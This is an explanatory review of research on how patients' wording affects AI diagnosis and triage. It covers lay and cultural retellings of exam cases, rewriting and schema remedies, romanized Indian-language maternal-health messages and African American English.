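Two other differences between the versions are harder to rule out as explanations. The generator produced the clinical versions at a temperature of 0.25 and the patient versions at 0.90. Temperature controls how random a model's word choices are, so the patient versions were more likely to contain odd phrasing for reasons unrelated to voice. The clinical versions are also in the third person, like the original exam questions, while the patient versions are in the first person.

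Researchers could separate these effects from the effect of voice by comparing the patient versions with a plain first-person account of the same length, also written at 0.90. In the October 2026 version of the paper, Singh and colleagues say their finding shows sensitivity to these particular retellings but does not prove that register alone is the cause.

The voices are synthetic, and the cultural one doesn't clearly match how any real community speaks. The shopkeeper says that the names of things "hide from my tongue like shy birds in a thicket", then recites his blood pressure and the result of his cognitive test. Real patients rarely know such results, and they leave out symptoms that an exam question would include. The retellings keep every fact from the original cases, which makes the comparison fair but the patients less believable.

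The three physicians gave the cultural voice the lowest realism score, but they hardly agreed about realism. Their agreement score was −0.014, about what chance would produce. Excluding the rater who gave every retelling full marks raised it to 0.226. No linguist or member of the communities concerned checked the voices.

Some evidence comes from real patients. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Study Finds Large Language Models Are Less Accurate Analyzing Patient-Written Summaries* describes a test of ten models on 63 genetic conditions. The models became less accurate when researchers replaced medical terms with common language, although seven of the ten still beat a Google search. According to the headline, they were also less accurate on summaries that patients had written themselves. This supports the general finding but provides no evidence about the two voices that Singh and colleagues invented.

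### Do the strongest models have the same problem?

The best open model in the test got only three-quarters of the cases right in the clinical voice. *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis* (Xia, 2026) tested much stronger models, including Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon. Xia rewrote 400 real outpatient and emergency cases in six registers: neutral, polite, less educated, anxious, dialectal and medically knowledgeable. Eight models diagnosed every version three times each in Chinese and English, for a total of 115,200 answers.

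Five of the eight were frontier models, the most capable available. They diagnosed between 91.3% and 99.1% of cases correctly, and each model's accuracy varied by less than three percentage points across the registers. Changing the register altered the content of the answers no more than asking the same question again did. When Xia compared Gemini 4 Carbon's answers to the neutral and less-educated versions case by case, the wording of the main diagnosis differed in 22 of the 400 cases, but only in details, such as whether stable angina involved a single vessel.

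This is good evidence that the best models don't lose ten points on ordinary cases when a patient sounds uneducated or anxious. It is weaker evidence about difficult cases, because the 400 cases covered 35 common conditions with typical symptoms and the models received all the relevant information. When accuracy is this high, a substantial relative rise in errors may also be hard to detect. If a model gets 5% of cases wrong, 26% more errors would raise that to only 6.3%. However, Xia found no consistent trend across the registers that would suggest such a rise.

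Xia suggests that register matters mainly in conversation, where the patient's wording can change what the model asks next. That may be true, but it can't explain why these two studies differ, because Singh and colleagues also gave their models the whole case at once. Likelier reasons are the strength of the models, the difficulty of the cases and the rewriting. Xia kept the medical content fixed, while most of Singh and colleagues' patient retellings gained relevant details. Xia also tested two small models, but their repeated answers agreed only 18% to 27% of the time, so the study can't show whether a patient's voice misleads small models more easily.

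### Telling the model to ignore the voice

Singh and colleagues tried several remedies. The simplest was an instruction to ignore how patients describe their symptoms and to focus on the clinical facts. They also had the models reason step by step before answering, and combined the two. Other methods converted the patient's account into a different form first. The table shows average accuracy for 11 models, and small discrepancies in the gap come from rounding:

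| Method | Clinical voice | Patient voices | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 64.5% | 54.7% | 9.8 |
| Ignore the patient's voice | 63.2% | 54.7% | 8.5 |
| Reason step by step | 67.6% | 58.6% | 9.0 |
| Reason step by step and ignore the voice | 66.3% | 58.7% | 7.7 |
| Rewrite as a clinical case, then answer | 63.3% | 58.6% | 4.7 |
| Fill in a fixed schema, then answer | 56.4% | 51.5% | 4.9 |
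| Schema plus reasoning agent and medical tools | 53.5% | 49.5% | 4.0 |

Telling the models to ignore the patient's voice barely helped them with cases told in patient voices. The gap between the clinical and patient voices narrowed by 14%, but only because the models did worse on the clinical voice. The team tried just one wording, so another might work better. However, Hong and colleagues similarly found that telling three models to disregard irrelevant text changed their accuracy on the misleading questions by half a point or less.

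The parrot case suggests that this happens because a model can label a detail irrelevant without removing its influence on the answer. In its step-by-step reasoning, the Llama model called the parrot a red herring but then used it as a clue.

### Rewriting the account first

A more effective method used the same model in two steps. The model first rewrote the patient's account as a short third-person clinical case, keeping every symptom, number, medicine and finding, and dropping money worries, family pressures, emotion and metaphor. It then answered the exam question from the rewrite, without seeing the patient's account again.

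This cut the penalty for the patient voices from 9.8 to 4.7 points. Accuracy rose by 3.9 points on those voices and fell by 1.2 on the clinical voice. In the shopkeeper's case, eight of the 11 models now chose Pick's disease for the cultural version, up from two. Results improved less for the socioeconomic version, where the number rose from two to five.

Rewriting raised average accuracy by 3.9 points, but it also turned 19.8% of the correct answers in the patient voices into wrong ones. The models had been right 54.7% of the time before rewriting, so about 11 cases in every 100 went from right to wrong, and about 15 must have gone from wrong to right. On these figures, a clinic that adopted the method would help more patients than it hurt, but some patients would get a wrong answer because of it.

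Part of the gain also comes from restoring the exam's original question. In the second step, the models received a question such as "What is the most likely diagnosis?" instead of the shopkeeper's "What's going on with me?" Rewriting reduced the gap by 3.3 points in the 207 cases where both patient versions already contained the original question word for word, compared with 5.6 points in the rest.

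Singh and colleagues take the success of rewriting as a sign that the models have trouble understanding patients' language, rather than lacking medical knowledge. The models evidently knew enough to answer more of the questions correctly than they first did. But rewriting removes unfamiliar phrases, irrelevant stories and hints about the speaker's background all at once, so we can't tell from its success whether the original problem was a reading error, distraction or speaker bias.

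After rewriting, only 23% of answers from one medical model, OpenBioLLM 8B, were in a usable form, and its accuracy fell to about 10%. The averages above exclude this model. With it included, rewriting changes overall accuracy from a 2.2-point gain to a 1.2-point loss, so a hospital would need to test the method on its own model first.

Hong and colleagues propose removing the distraction without rewriting anything. Their method, EXCISE, hides each sentence from the model in turn and finds the one that most affects its answer. That sentence could be a distraction or the key symptom, so EXCISE blocks it only if the model's internal activity indicates that it doesn't fit the rest of the case. On their hardest questions, EXCISE raised the accuracy of three small models by 17 to 23 points, while a form of rewriting raised it by 3 to 15. On questions with no distracting sentence, EXCISE lowered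 accuracy by about two points.

EXCISE would probably help less with a real patient's account, where worries and facts often share a sentence. The shopkeeper says in one sentence that he put off seeing a doctor, that the insurance copay wipes out his week's profit, and that he has been getting by on coffee. Blocking that sentence to remove the worry about money would also remove the delay and the coffee.

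### Closing the gap by making the better-served group worse off

The schema was a fixed form with fields such as age, symptoms, medications and test results. The model filled it in from the patient's account and then answered from the form alone. This narrowed the gap between the clinical and patient voices about as much as rewriting did, but only because accuracy fell more in the clinical voice (8.1 points) than in the patient voices (3.2 points).

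The schema lost too much information. According to a judge model, it retained 72% to 73% of the facts in the patient voices, compared with 81% to 84% for the rewrites. It had no field for exposures or home remedies, and its instructions required the model to remove any mention of a home remedy, even though a remedy can cause a symptom or interact with a drug. Adding a reasoning agent and medical tools, such as reference ranges for laboratory tests, produced the smallest gap in the table but also the lowest accuracy, so a hospital that chose a system by its gap alone would pick the least accurate one.

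Rewriting clearly helps patients compared with answering directly, but it helps them no more than step-by-step reasoning does, as both methods reached 58.6% accuracy in the patient voices. The gap between the clinical and patient voices is smaller with rewriting only because its accuracy in the clinical voice is 4.3 points lower. The comparison is a little unfair, as the models answered from the rewrite without reasoning step by step. Singh and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, which might help patients more than either does alone.

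### What the rewrites made up

The models often added or inferred details, although they were instructed not to. Of the rewrites from the patient voices, 34% stated a numeric age that the patient had not given, and half of those ages were off by eight years or more. An invented vital sign, laboratory value or dose appeared in 29% of rewrites from the socioeconomic voice, 19% from the cultural voice and even 8% from clinical accounts. Ministral 8B invented details most often, in 39% of its rewrites from the patient voices, and Gemma 3 12B least often, in 5%.

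About 12% of the invented values matched the original exam question, which the models were not shown during the test. The models had presumably memorized some of the questions in training, so memorization may have contributed to the results after all. A real patient's blood pressure isn't in any training text, so any value a model supplied would be a guess.

Each clinically relevant detail invented in a rewrite also lowered the chance of a correct answer by about one percentage point, and rewrites from the patient voices contained two or three on average. Omissions lowered accuracy more. Rewrites kept 96% of the facts from clinical accounts but only 81% to 84% from patients' accounts, and this difference accounted for most of the remaining gap.

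Counts of lost facts depend on how the counting method handles everyday wording. Xia searched the models' answers for the standard medical terms, but the models had written "a heavy pressure in the chest" where the answer key had "retrosternal crushing pain". As a result, the main symptom seemed to be missing from most of the answers to less-educated patients. Singh and colleagues used a language model as the judge, which should handle paraphrases better, but no clinician checked its counts.

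An invented detail could do more harm in a clinic than in an exam if the rewrite entered the patient's record. Singh and colleagues recommend keeping the patient's own account visible to the clinician and allowing the rewrite to include only values that appear in that account. Software could check the numbers by comparing the two texts. It would have more trouble checking "no known drug allergies", which the models often added for patients who had never mentioned allergies.

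## Maternal health messages in India typed in Roman letters

Khullar and colleagues tested models on messages that real families had sent to a maternal health service in India, whereas the patient voices in the exam-case study were written by a model. Most of the families' messages were typed in Roman letters, and the models mislabeled these more often than messages in native scripts, such as the Devanagari used for Hindi. The models missed about a third of emergencies in every script, so missed emergencies account for little of the difference. More often, the models decided that a fairly clear romanized question was too vague to judge.

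### The messages and their labels

The service belongs to a non-profit that takes questions about pregnancy and newborn babies over WhatsApp. From about 133,000 conversations, the team drew 3,153 single messages in English, Hindi, Telugu, Kannada, Marathi, Punjabi and Nepali. Of these, 1,774 were romanized, 1,058 were in native script and 321 were in English. People typed over 80% of the Hindi messages and 73% of the Telugu ones in Roman letters, but fewer than half of those in Kannada, Marathi and Nepali.

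The models had to give each message one of three labels. "Emergency" means that the message describes, or could plausibly describe, a symptom that needs urgent care. "Non-emergency" covers concerns that clearly don't need urgent care, such as questions about diet. "Insufficient information" is for messages too vague to judge, such as "I am a BP patient". The prompt listed emergency symptoms and instructed the models to choose "emergency" over "insufficient information" when in doubt. They also had to treat any headache, back pain or dizziness as an emergency, so a missed emergency in this study could be a backache as well as a haemorrhage.

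In the first version of the paper, two of the tested models also helped produce the reference labels. That could have inflated their scores, since a model is likely to give the same label again. In the revised version, people labelled every message. When annotators independently labelled 200 of the messages, they agreed on 87.5% of them, so some of the models' errors are probably on messages that people would also disagree about.

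The team tested eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3-80B and Sarvam-M, which its developers optimized for Indian languages. All eight are much less capable than the strongest models of late 2026.

### How F1 works

Khullar and colleagues report most of their results as F1 scores. F1 combines precision, the share of a model's emergency flags that are right, with recall, the share of real emergencies that it flags:

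$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose 20 out of 100 messages are emergencies. A model flags 16 messages, and 12 of those are real emergencies. Its precision is 12/16, or 75%, and its recall is 12/20, or 60%. F1 is then 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35, or about 67%. The model made 12 mistakes in 100 messages (four false alarms and eight missed emergencies), so an F1 of 67% doesn't mean it got 33% of the messages wrong.

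The team calculated F1 for each of the three labels and averaged the results, weighting each label by the number of messages that truly had it. Only 2.4% of the messages truly belonged under "insufficient information", so that label has almost no weight in the average. If a model wrongly gives it to a question about diet, recall for non-emergencies falls a little, but the label's loss of precision hardly affects the weighted F1.

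GPT-4o's weighted F1 was 78.5% for native script and 75.9% for Roman script, a gap of 2.6 points. The gap is larger in the paper's counts of right and wrong answers: GPT-4o mislabeled 25.7% of the native-script messages and 32.4% of the romanized ones, a difference of 6.7 points.

### Some languages lose much more than others

These are the weighted F1 scores of two of the models, in percent:

| Language | GPT-4o, native | GPT-4o, Roman | Gap | Qwen3-80B, native | Qwen3-80B, Roman | Gap |
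|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 82.6 | 79.9 | 2.7 | 82.0 | 77.8 | 4.2 |
| Kannada | 77.8 | 75.0 | 2.8 | 81.8 | 59.5 | 22.3 |
| Marathi | 68.6 | 64.9 | 3.7 | 67.4 | 55.9 | 11.5 |
| Punjabi | 86.5 | 78.3 | 8.2 | 85.0 | 73.5 | 11.5 |
| Telugu | 81.5 | 73.1 | 8.4 | 77.6 | 66.6 | 11.0 |
| Nepali | 80.7 | 71.8 | 8.9 | 80.1 | 68.3 | 11.8 |
| All six | 78.5 | 75.9 | 2.6 | 78.2 | 70.5 | 7.7 |

The gap is small for Hindi in both models, but for Kannada Qwen3-80B lost 22 points while GPT-4o lost three. Nepali had the largest drops across the eight models, up to 24 points. Sarvam-M lost nearly seven points overall, despite its focus on Indian languages.

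GPT-4o's gap for all six languages together is smaller than its gap in any one of them because the romanized and native-script messages contain different mixes of languages. Hindi, which the models handle fairly well, makes up 40% of the romanized messages but only 15% of the native-script ones. The overall figures therefore understate how much romanization reduces performance for a given speaker.

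People who type in Roman letters may also write about different problems, or more hastily. To rule this out, the team took 453 English questions from HealthBench, a set of health conversations that physicians had sorted by urgency, and had GPT-4o translate each one into all six languages in both scripts. Five models scored 5.4 points lower on average on the romanized versions. This is good evidence that the script itself matters, if GPT-4o's romanized translations were as faithful as its native-script ones. *The Invisible Gap* (2026) says that the ability of models to write long, accurate romanized text in Indian languages has not yet been characterized, so equal faithfulness cannot be assumed for every language.

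### Missed emergencies and "insufficient information"

The first version of the paper put missed emergencies at 5.3% for English, 6.5% for native script and 7.7% for Roman script. The revised version, with its new reference labels, gives much higher figures. This is how the four best models labelled the messages on average:

| Correct label and model's label | English | Native script | Roman script |
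|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency, labelled emergency | 68.1% | 66.8% | 65.4% |
| Emergency, labelled non-emergency | 16.1% | 21.2% | 15.3% |
| Emergency, labelled insufficient information | 15.8% | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| Non-emergency, labelled non-emergency | 77.3% | 83.4% | 67.4% |
| Non-emergency, labelled emergency | 2.5% | 3.8% | 7.4% |
| Non-emergency, labelled insufficient information | 20.2% | 12.8% | 25.2% |

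The models failed to flag 31.9% of emergencies in English, 33.2% in native script and 34.6% in Roman script. The 1.4-point difference between the scripts is small given that the models missed about a third of emergencies in both. However, the models were less likely to call romanized emergencies non-emergencies outright.

The effect of script also varied widely between languages, which the average does not show. GPT-4o flagged 80.0% of Punjabi emergencies in native script but only 67.2% in Roman script. For Marathi, it flagged 38.6% in native script and 52.4% in Roman script. Switching from Roman to native script would therefore not help a Marathi-speaking mother, and GPT-4o would be a poor choice for her in either script.

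Romanization affected routine questions most. The models classified a quarter of the romanized non-emergencies as having too little information, twice the rate for native script. They did the same with almost a fifth of the romanized emergencies, despite the instruction to prefer "emergency" when in doubt.

The effect on a mother waiting for an answer would depend on what the service does with the label. If it immediately asks her for more detail, and she sees the question and replies, an emergency might be delayed by only a few minutes. If her message joins the ordinary queue, a woman who is bleeding could wait as long as someone asking what to eat. Routine questions given the same label also cause trouble, because nurses have to sort through them to find the few emergencies. The study measured errors but not delays, because all the messages were historical and no patient received these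 labels.

### Did the models misread the messages or misjudge them?

One woman asked in romanized Hindi what she should and shouldn't do in her eighth month of pregnancy: "8 month kya kuch krna chaiye ky ni krna chaiye". GPT-4o correctly described this as a general inquiry about what to do or avoid at eight months, but labelled it "insufficient information". It labelled a very similar Marathi question in native script as a non-emergency, so the first label looks like a decision error.

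However, GPT-4o gave its explanation after the label, so the explanation may not show how it reached its decision. Khullar and colleagues therefore ran a second test with Qwen3-32B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. They used GPT-5.1 to judge whether that reasoning showed an adequate understanding of the message. In a check, GPT-5.1's judgments matched human judgments about 86% of the time.

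Qwen3-32B had understood 73% of the romanized Hindi messages that it mislabeled, compared with 47% for Punjabi, 39% for Marathi, 34% for Nepali, 26% for Telugu and 19% for Kannada. Across all six languages, it had understood about 299 of the 657 mislabeled messages (decision errors) and misread the other 358 (reading errors). The idea that models understand romanized messages but fail to act on them fits Hindi well but not Kannada or Telugu.

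The judge's instructions include an example of a serious reading error. A woman writes in romanized Punjabi that she is seven months pregnant and can't feel the baby moving, and the model misreads this as a message about a seven-month-old baby who isn't moving. Both situations would be alarming, but they call for different help.

To test for decision errors more cleanly, the team kept only the HealthBench translation pairs in which the model had interpreted both the native and romanized versions correctly. On these pairs, the model scored 74.8% in native script, 74.7% in English and 70.9% in Roman script. Roman script still lowered scores by 11.2 points for Kannada, 8.9 for Marathi and 2.0 for Hindi, but raised them slightly for Punjabi. In one case, a patient had stomach pain and a fever three days after colon surgery. The model's response to the romanized Hindi identified all of this and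 described the symptoms as red flags needing immediate care, but labelled the case "conditionally emergent" instead of "emergent". The "conditionally emergent" label is for cases where the urgency depends on something the patient hasn't mentioned.

Some of that penalty could still come from small misunderstandings, because the judge was told to accept readings that missed minor details. But there is other evidence that models can understand a message and still mishandle the decision. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) describes a triage system at Noora Health, a non-profit whose nurses answer more than 50,000 medical queries a month on WhatsApp. The system first translates every query into English. Originally, a model then checked the translation against a list of danger signs to decide whether the query was an emergency,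 and in a test it caught 56.5% of emergencies. When the team replaced the list with detailed rules written by clinicians, the same model caught 83.7% from the same translations.

Noora Health now uses the model only to identify symptoms and details such as the stage of pregnancy, and a conventional program applies the rules. This version caught 81.0% of emergencies, about as many as when the model applied the rules itself from its prompt, but staff can now see which step caused an error. In one missed emergency, a pregnant woman had a blood pressure of 167. The model correctly extracted severe hypertension, but the rule for it covered only women enrolled as high-risk, and she wasn't. The clinicians could fix that by widening the rule, without retraining the model.

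### English words may help

In the first version of the paper by Khullar and colleagues, Romanized messages that contained English scored 80.3%, and those without any English scored 70.4%. If unusual language confuses a model, the messages that mixed Hindi and English should have scored lower.

This finding runs against a common view, reported in the survey *Code-Mixing and Code-Switching for Text in the LLM Era* (Gupta, Jayarao and colleagues, 2026), that models often struggle with mixed languages and become less grammatical, factual and safe. The two findings are compatible if mixed text is harder than plain English but easier than a romanized Indian language on its own. In *Evaluating Cross-lingual Knowledge Consistency in Code-Mixed vis-a-vis Indian Languages*, Mazumder, Pathak and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when they tested nine open models on general knowledge. Accuracy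 in Indian languages was as much as 50 points below English, while accuracy on code-mixed versions was within about five points of English.

In medical messages, the English words are often the ones that matter most for triage. Noora Health's list of patient phrases includes "bleeding ho rahi hai" (there is bleeding) and "bachcha move nahi kar raha" (the baby isn't moving). A model that recognizes only "bleeding" can still detect the danger sign in the first phrase, but it has no English word to rely on when a patient writes "jhatkay" (fits).

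The 10-point difference doesn't prove that adding English improves a message, because different people wrote the two kinds. Those who use English may also explain their symptoms more fully, or may more often be Hindi speakers, whose messages the models handle better. A paired test could settle this by replacing single words, such as "dard" with "pain", and changing nothing else. Until then, the result is a good reason to doubt that code-mixing itself causes the triage failures, but it doesn't justify telling patients to write in English.

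Other medical studies of Hindi-English questions don't answer this either. *MedSumm* (2024), an early dataset, used questions that a model had converted from English into Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. *Understanding User Intent in Code-Mixed Sexual and Reproductive Health Queries* (Dey and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,161 real questions, most of them in Hinglish, from a pilot chatbot used by 488 women in informal settlements in Mumbai. It tested whether models could sort each question into one of eight topics and then one of 40 subtopics, without being shown any examples.

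GPT-5 scored highest, at 0.784 on a version of F1 that gives partial credit when the topic is right but the subtopic is wrong. Sarvam-M scored 0.757, but Airavata, another model built for Indian languages, scored only 0.404. Most models identified the broad topic but often missed the specific question when it involved a euphemism, a colloquial expression or a local custom. Dey and colleagues had no plain Hindi or plain English versions of the messages to compare, so they couldn't tell whether mixing the languages caused these errors. A euphemism for sex, for example, might be just as hard to interpret in pure Hindi.

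Their data also include English words spelled by ear. One woman asked, "Det ke pahele piryat q aata hai" ("Why do periods come before the date?"), spelling "date" as "det" and "period" as "piryat". A model that benefits from English vocabulary may lose that benefit with such spellings.

### Converting messages back into native script

If a model handles native script better, one remedy is to convert romanized messages to native script before triage. Khullar and colleagues had GPT-4o convert the messages, then tested two models on them. GPT-4o's weighted F1 rose from 75.9% (75.3% in the paper's first version) to 80.1%, and Qwen3-80B's rose from 70.5% to 78.0%. Translating the messages into English helped less, raising the scores to 78.9% and 77.1%. The researchers suggest that translation changes the meaning more than transliteration does.

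These averages don't show whether the models caught more emergencies, because weighted F1 can rise even when a model misses more of them. The team also tried having the model convert the message, reason step by step and choose a label in one go. Applied to every romanized message, this raised GPT-4o's weighted F1 from 75.9% to 77.7% but cut the share of emergencies it caught from 64.3% to 51.7%, which means it would miss about 13 more out of every 100.

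Step-by-step reasoning, a possible cause other than the conversion, seems to do little damage on its own. When the team compared prompts on 500 unconverted messages, GPT-4o caught 60% of emergencies with such reasoning and 61% without it. Qwen3-80B caught slightly more emergencies overall after conversion, though fewer in Punjabi and Kannada.

The method that worked best converts only the messages that need it. The model first labels the original text. If it answers "emergency" or "non-emergency", the label stands. If it answers "insufficient information", the model converts the message, reasons about it and labels it again. The results for romanized messages were:

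| Method | GPT-4o, F1 | GPT-4o, emergencies caught | Qwen3-80B, F1 | Qwen3-80B, emergencies caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label the original text | 75.9% | 64.3% | 70.5% | 63.9% |
| Convert and reason about every message | 77.7% | 51.7% | 77.1% | 65.3% |
| Convert only the unclear ones | 82.5% | 69.3% | 76.4% | 71.5% |

Selective conversion can't make the model miss an emergency it has already flagged, because the model doesn't classify that message again. It also takes less computation, since GPT-4o converted only 24% of the messages and Qwen3-80B 16%. But it can't correct the error when the model has confidently classified an emergency as a non-emergency, and the four best models made this error on about 15% of romanized emergencies. GPT-4o still missed three in ten emergencies.

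*MATRI* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a WhatsApp chatbot that answers pregnancy questions in English, Hindi and Assamese by searching medical guidelines. Here too, translating questions into English before the search made the answers slightly less correct and slightly worse at flagging emergencies. The differences were only 0.04 to 0.05 on a three-point scale, and a language model did the scoring. Noora Health still translates every message, citing the script gap, but Jagga and colleagues tested only translated messages, so their results don't show whether translation helps or hurts.

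As with rewriting in clinical prose, nurses would need to see the original message beside the converted one, in case the conversion is wrong.

### Would the script gap cause two million errors?

Khullar and colleagues estimate that the script gap could cause nearly 2 million excess errors at their partner organization alone. The calculation multiplies three numbers:

$$41{,}000{,}000 \times 0.56 \times 0.086 \approx 1{,}970{,}000$$

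The organization's programs have reached 41 million caregivers and patients since 2014. Roman script is used in 56% of messages, and the average penalty for romanized messages is 8.6% (8.5% in the first version, which makes almost no difference to the result).

The weakest step is the first, which assumes that everyone reached since 2014 sent one message to a model. Many of them were reached years before any service could have used a language model for triage, and nothing indicates that all 41 million have used the WhatsApp chat. One message per person is a reasonable average for people who have joined such a service. In a trial of the MATRI chatbot, only 21% of almost 15,000 users sent a real question or comment in the first two weeks, but those who did sent about five each, an average of 1.1 per user. The problem is the number of people, since the organization's own pool held 133,000 conversations,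 and Noora Health, at 50,000 queries a month, would need 68 years to receive 41 million.

The 56% comes from a sample in which the researchers made sure that every language was represented. The whole service may have a different mix of languages, and therefore a different share of romanized messages. If Hindi speakers account for more of the service's messages than of the sample's, the true share is probably higher, because they romanize more than most.

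Finally, the calculation treats the 8.6% as an extra error rate, when it is a gap in performance scores averaged across models and languages. This is a mistake in principle, as the F1 example showed, but it makes little difference here. Counting wrong labels directly gives a gap of 6.7 points for GPT-4o and 8.0 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which would reduce the total to between 1.5 and 1.8 million. The choice of model matters more, since an organization would use one model, not the average of eight.

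If a service received 50,000 messages a month, 56% of them romanized, those two error gaps would produce roughly 1,900 to 2,200 extra errors a month. Most would be routine questions labelled as unclear or as emergencies, and staff could correct many of them. At Noora Health, nurses and doctors make the final decision. Its current system had handled 152,421 queries since June 2026 and flagged 28,535 as emergencies, of which the nurses judged 17.8% to be false alarms. They reported no increase in missed emergencies, although a nurse under time pressure can also miss one. Noora Health plans a randomized trial to test whether its chatbot improves patients' health.

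## African American English and the advice a model gives

African American English (AAE) shares most of its spelling and vocabulary with standard American English, but some of its grammar works differently, so a reader can misunderstand a sentence in which every word looks familiar. Models answer general test questions less accurately when the questions are written in AAE, and they associate the dialect with negative traits. There is much less evidence on whether the dialect changes the medical advice they give. In the most direct test, *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) gave three models the same health questions in both varieties and found that the advice differed only slightly on average.

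### Grammar that carries timing

In AAE, "be" can mark something that happens regularly, as in "I be out every Friday" (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*). Speakers can also leave out "is", as in "She a nurse", and use "done" for a completed action, as in "she done left already". A stressed "been" places an event in the distant past, or means that something has been true for a long time.

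A patient's account of when something happened can depend on these small words. The following sentences are invented illustrations, and no study tested them:

| Sentence | Meaning in AAE | Possible misreading |
|---|---|---|
| "My chest be hurting" | It hurts from time to time | It hurts right now |
| "My chest hurting" | It hurts right now | It hurts in general |
| "She done took her pills" | She has already taken them | She has finished the course |
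| "I BEEN took my insulin" | I took it a long time ago | I took it recently |

Someone whose chest hurts right now may need an ambulance. If the pain comes and goes, a doctor would still want to see them soon, but would also ask what brings it on. The time of a patient's last insulin dose affects whether another is safe, because taking more while the first is still working could cause dangerously low blood sugar.

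People who don't speak AAE often misunderstand stressed "been". For *Carrying the New Wave into Syntax* (1975), the linguist John Rickford asked people whether a woman is still married if somebody says "She BEEN married". Most Black respondents said yes, which is correct, and most white respondents said no.

Writing makes this harder because it doesn't usually show stress. One of Tonneau and colleagues' test sentences is "I been having tremors for a week", where "for a week" makes the timing clear. Without those words, the tremors could be recent or could go back years, and a model would need a follow-up question to tell which. When patients speak instead of typing, speech recognition may drop the small words.

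### Accuracy on general test questions

Two studies from 2025 measured how much accuracy models lose in AAE, though neither focused on medicine. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, had a language model convert 2,850 exam questions and 1,333 logic puzzles into AAE, following 11 grammatical features. They then gave both versions to seven models. These are the results for GPT-4 Turbo, the strongest of the seven, and the average drop for all of them:

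| Subject | GPT-4 Turbo, standard English | GPT-4 Turbo, AAE | Average drop, seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and mathematics | 82.1% | 74.5% | 7.3 points |
| Social science | 85.3% | 71.1% | 11.0 points |
| Humanities | 80.4% | 68.7% | 10.3 points |
| Logic | 63.8% | 62.0% | 3.8 points |

Some of the drop could come from converting the questions into AAE, which may have lost a little of their meaning. AAE speakers rated the converted sentences 7.97 out of 10 for realism, but semantic equivalence was 93.7% when the team converted questions back into standard English.

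Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, found much smaller losses. They converted questions to AAE with software that applies grammatical rules one at a time, and tested three models on three question sets. Accuracy on the AAE versions ranged from 3.6 points lower to 0.1 points higher than on the originals. GPT-4o-mini lost 2.3 points on the exam collection that Zhou's team had used.

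Pan and colleagues give more weight to a second figure, which covers only the questions a model had answered correctly in standard English. On that exam collection, GPT-4o-mini got 7.7% of those questions wrong in AAE. This figure measures how often the change in wording turned a correct answer into a wrong one, but it leaves out the questions that went from wrong to right. The model had answered 71.5% of all the questions correctly in standard English, so it lost about 5.5 percentage points and must have gained back roughly three on questions it had originally gotten wrong. Some of these changes would probably have happened after any rewording.

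The losses are more likely to come from misreading than from bias against the speaker, since prejudice is an unlikely reason to get a physics question wrong. Pan's team also traced much of the loss to three dialect rules: using "it" where standard English has "there" ("It's blood in my urine" means "There's blood in my urine"), leaving out "is" before a noun, and using "y'all". Each rule by itself accounted for at least 45% of the lost accuracy on the questions where it applied. None of the three concerns timing, so these results don't show how often models misread "be" or "been".

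Both studies used models that are now old. The late-2026 frontier models that Xia tested lost almost no accuracy on typical medical cases when the patient's wording was in dialect. The losses in AAE may also have shrunk, but nobody seems to have repeated the two studies on models this recent.

### Searching for a medical answer

Some medical chatbots, such as the pregnancy service MATRI, search a collection of documents before they answer. If the search fails, even a model that understands AAE may answer from the wrong material. In *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026) tested six search systems on 112,165 doctors' replies from an online health service. They used software to rewrite each of 4,999 patients' standard English questions in AAE three times, then checked where the doctor's original reply appeared in the results.

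The score for each search is one divided by the position of the right reply, so first place scores 1 and second place 0.5. All six systems scored lower on the AAE versions, by 0.02 to 0.05 on average. A gap of 0.05 would result if the right reply fell from first to second place for one patient in ten.

The rewritten questions aren't very convincing. One begins "Hi docta, how might can that renal functions be monitored in one patient", which few people of any background would write. Tang and colleagues say that this kind of noise probably exaggerates the effect of dialect.

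The gap was usually larger on 647 real questions that a classifier had picked out as resembling AAE. But these patients were asking about different things. The words that distinguished their questions included "she", "periods" and "baby", which reflect topic rather than dialect. The classifier also had only the text to go on. One question it picked contains "she notice she had a lump", which could equally come from someone typing fast or writing in a second language.

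A lower rank for one doctor's reply doesn't necessarily lead to worse advice, because another doctor's reply near the top might be just as useful. Tang and colleagues didn't judge the other replies or have a chatbot answer from them.

### Prejudice without any mention of race

Hofmann, Kalluri, Jurafsky and King (2024) showed in *Nature* that dialect alone can make a model judge a person more harshly. Their study, *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted an old experiment in which listeners rate the same speaker in two dialects. They gave models tweets in African American English and standard English versions with the same meaning, in prompts such as "A person who says [tweet] is". They compared the probabilities the models assigned to different adjectives as the next word.

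*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) reports that most of the models associated AAE with worse traits than any human stereotypes of African Americans recorded since the 1930s. The associations were more favourable when the prompt stated the person's race. Larger models were no better, and training on human feedback widened the gap between the associations with dialect and those with stated race, apparently because it taught models to avoid open racism without removing the underlying associations.

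The models also made harsher decisions about AAE writers. The KevinMD opinion piece *AI bias in health care reads the writer not the symptom* (2026) reports that they assigned these writers less prestigious jobs and more often convicted them or sentenced them to death. It presents this as evidence that medical AI "punishes patients for how they write". The worry is reasonable, but none of these decisions was medical. A model could associate AAE with negative stereotypes and still advise an AAE writer with chest pain to go to hospital.

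Studies from 2026 show that the problem persists in newer models and extends to other dialects. Abdullah and Orji gave ten open models 260 sentences in four varieties of English and measured associations with adjectives relevant to housing, such as "reliable" or "messy". For each adjective they calculated

$$q = \text{score after the dialect sentence} - \text{score after the standard sentence}$$

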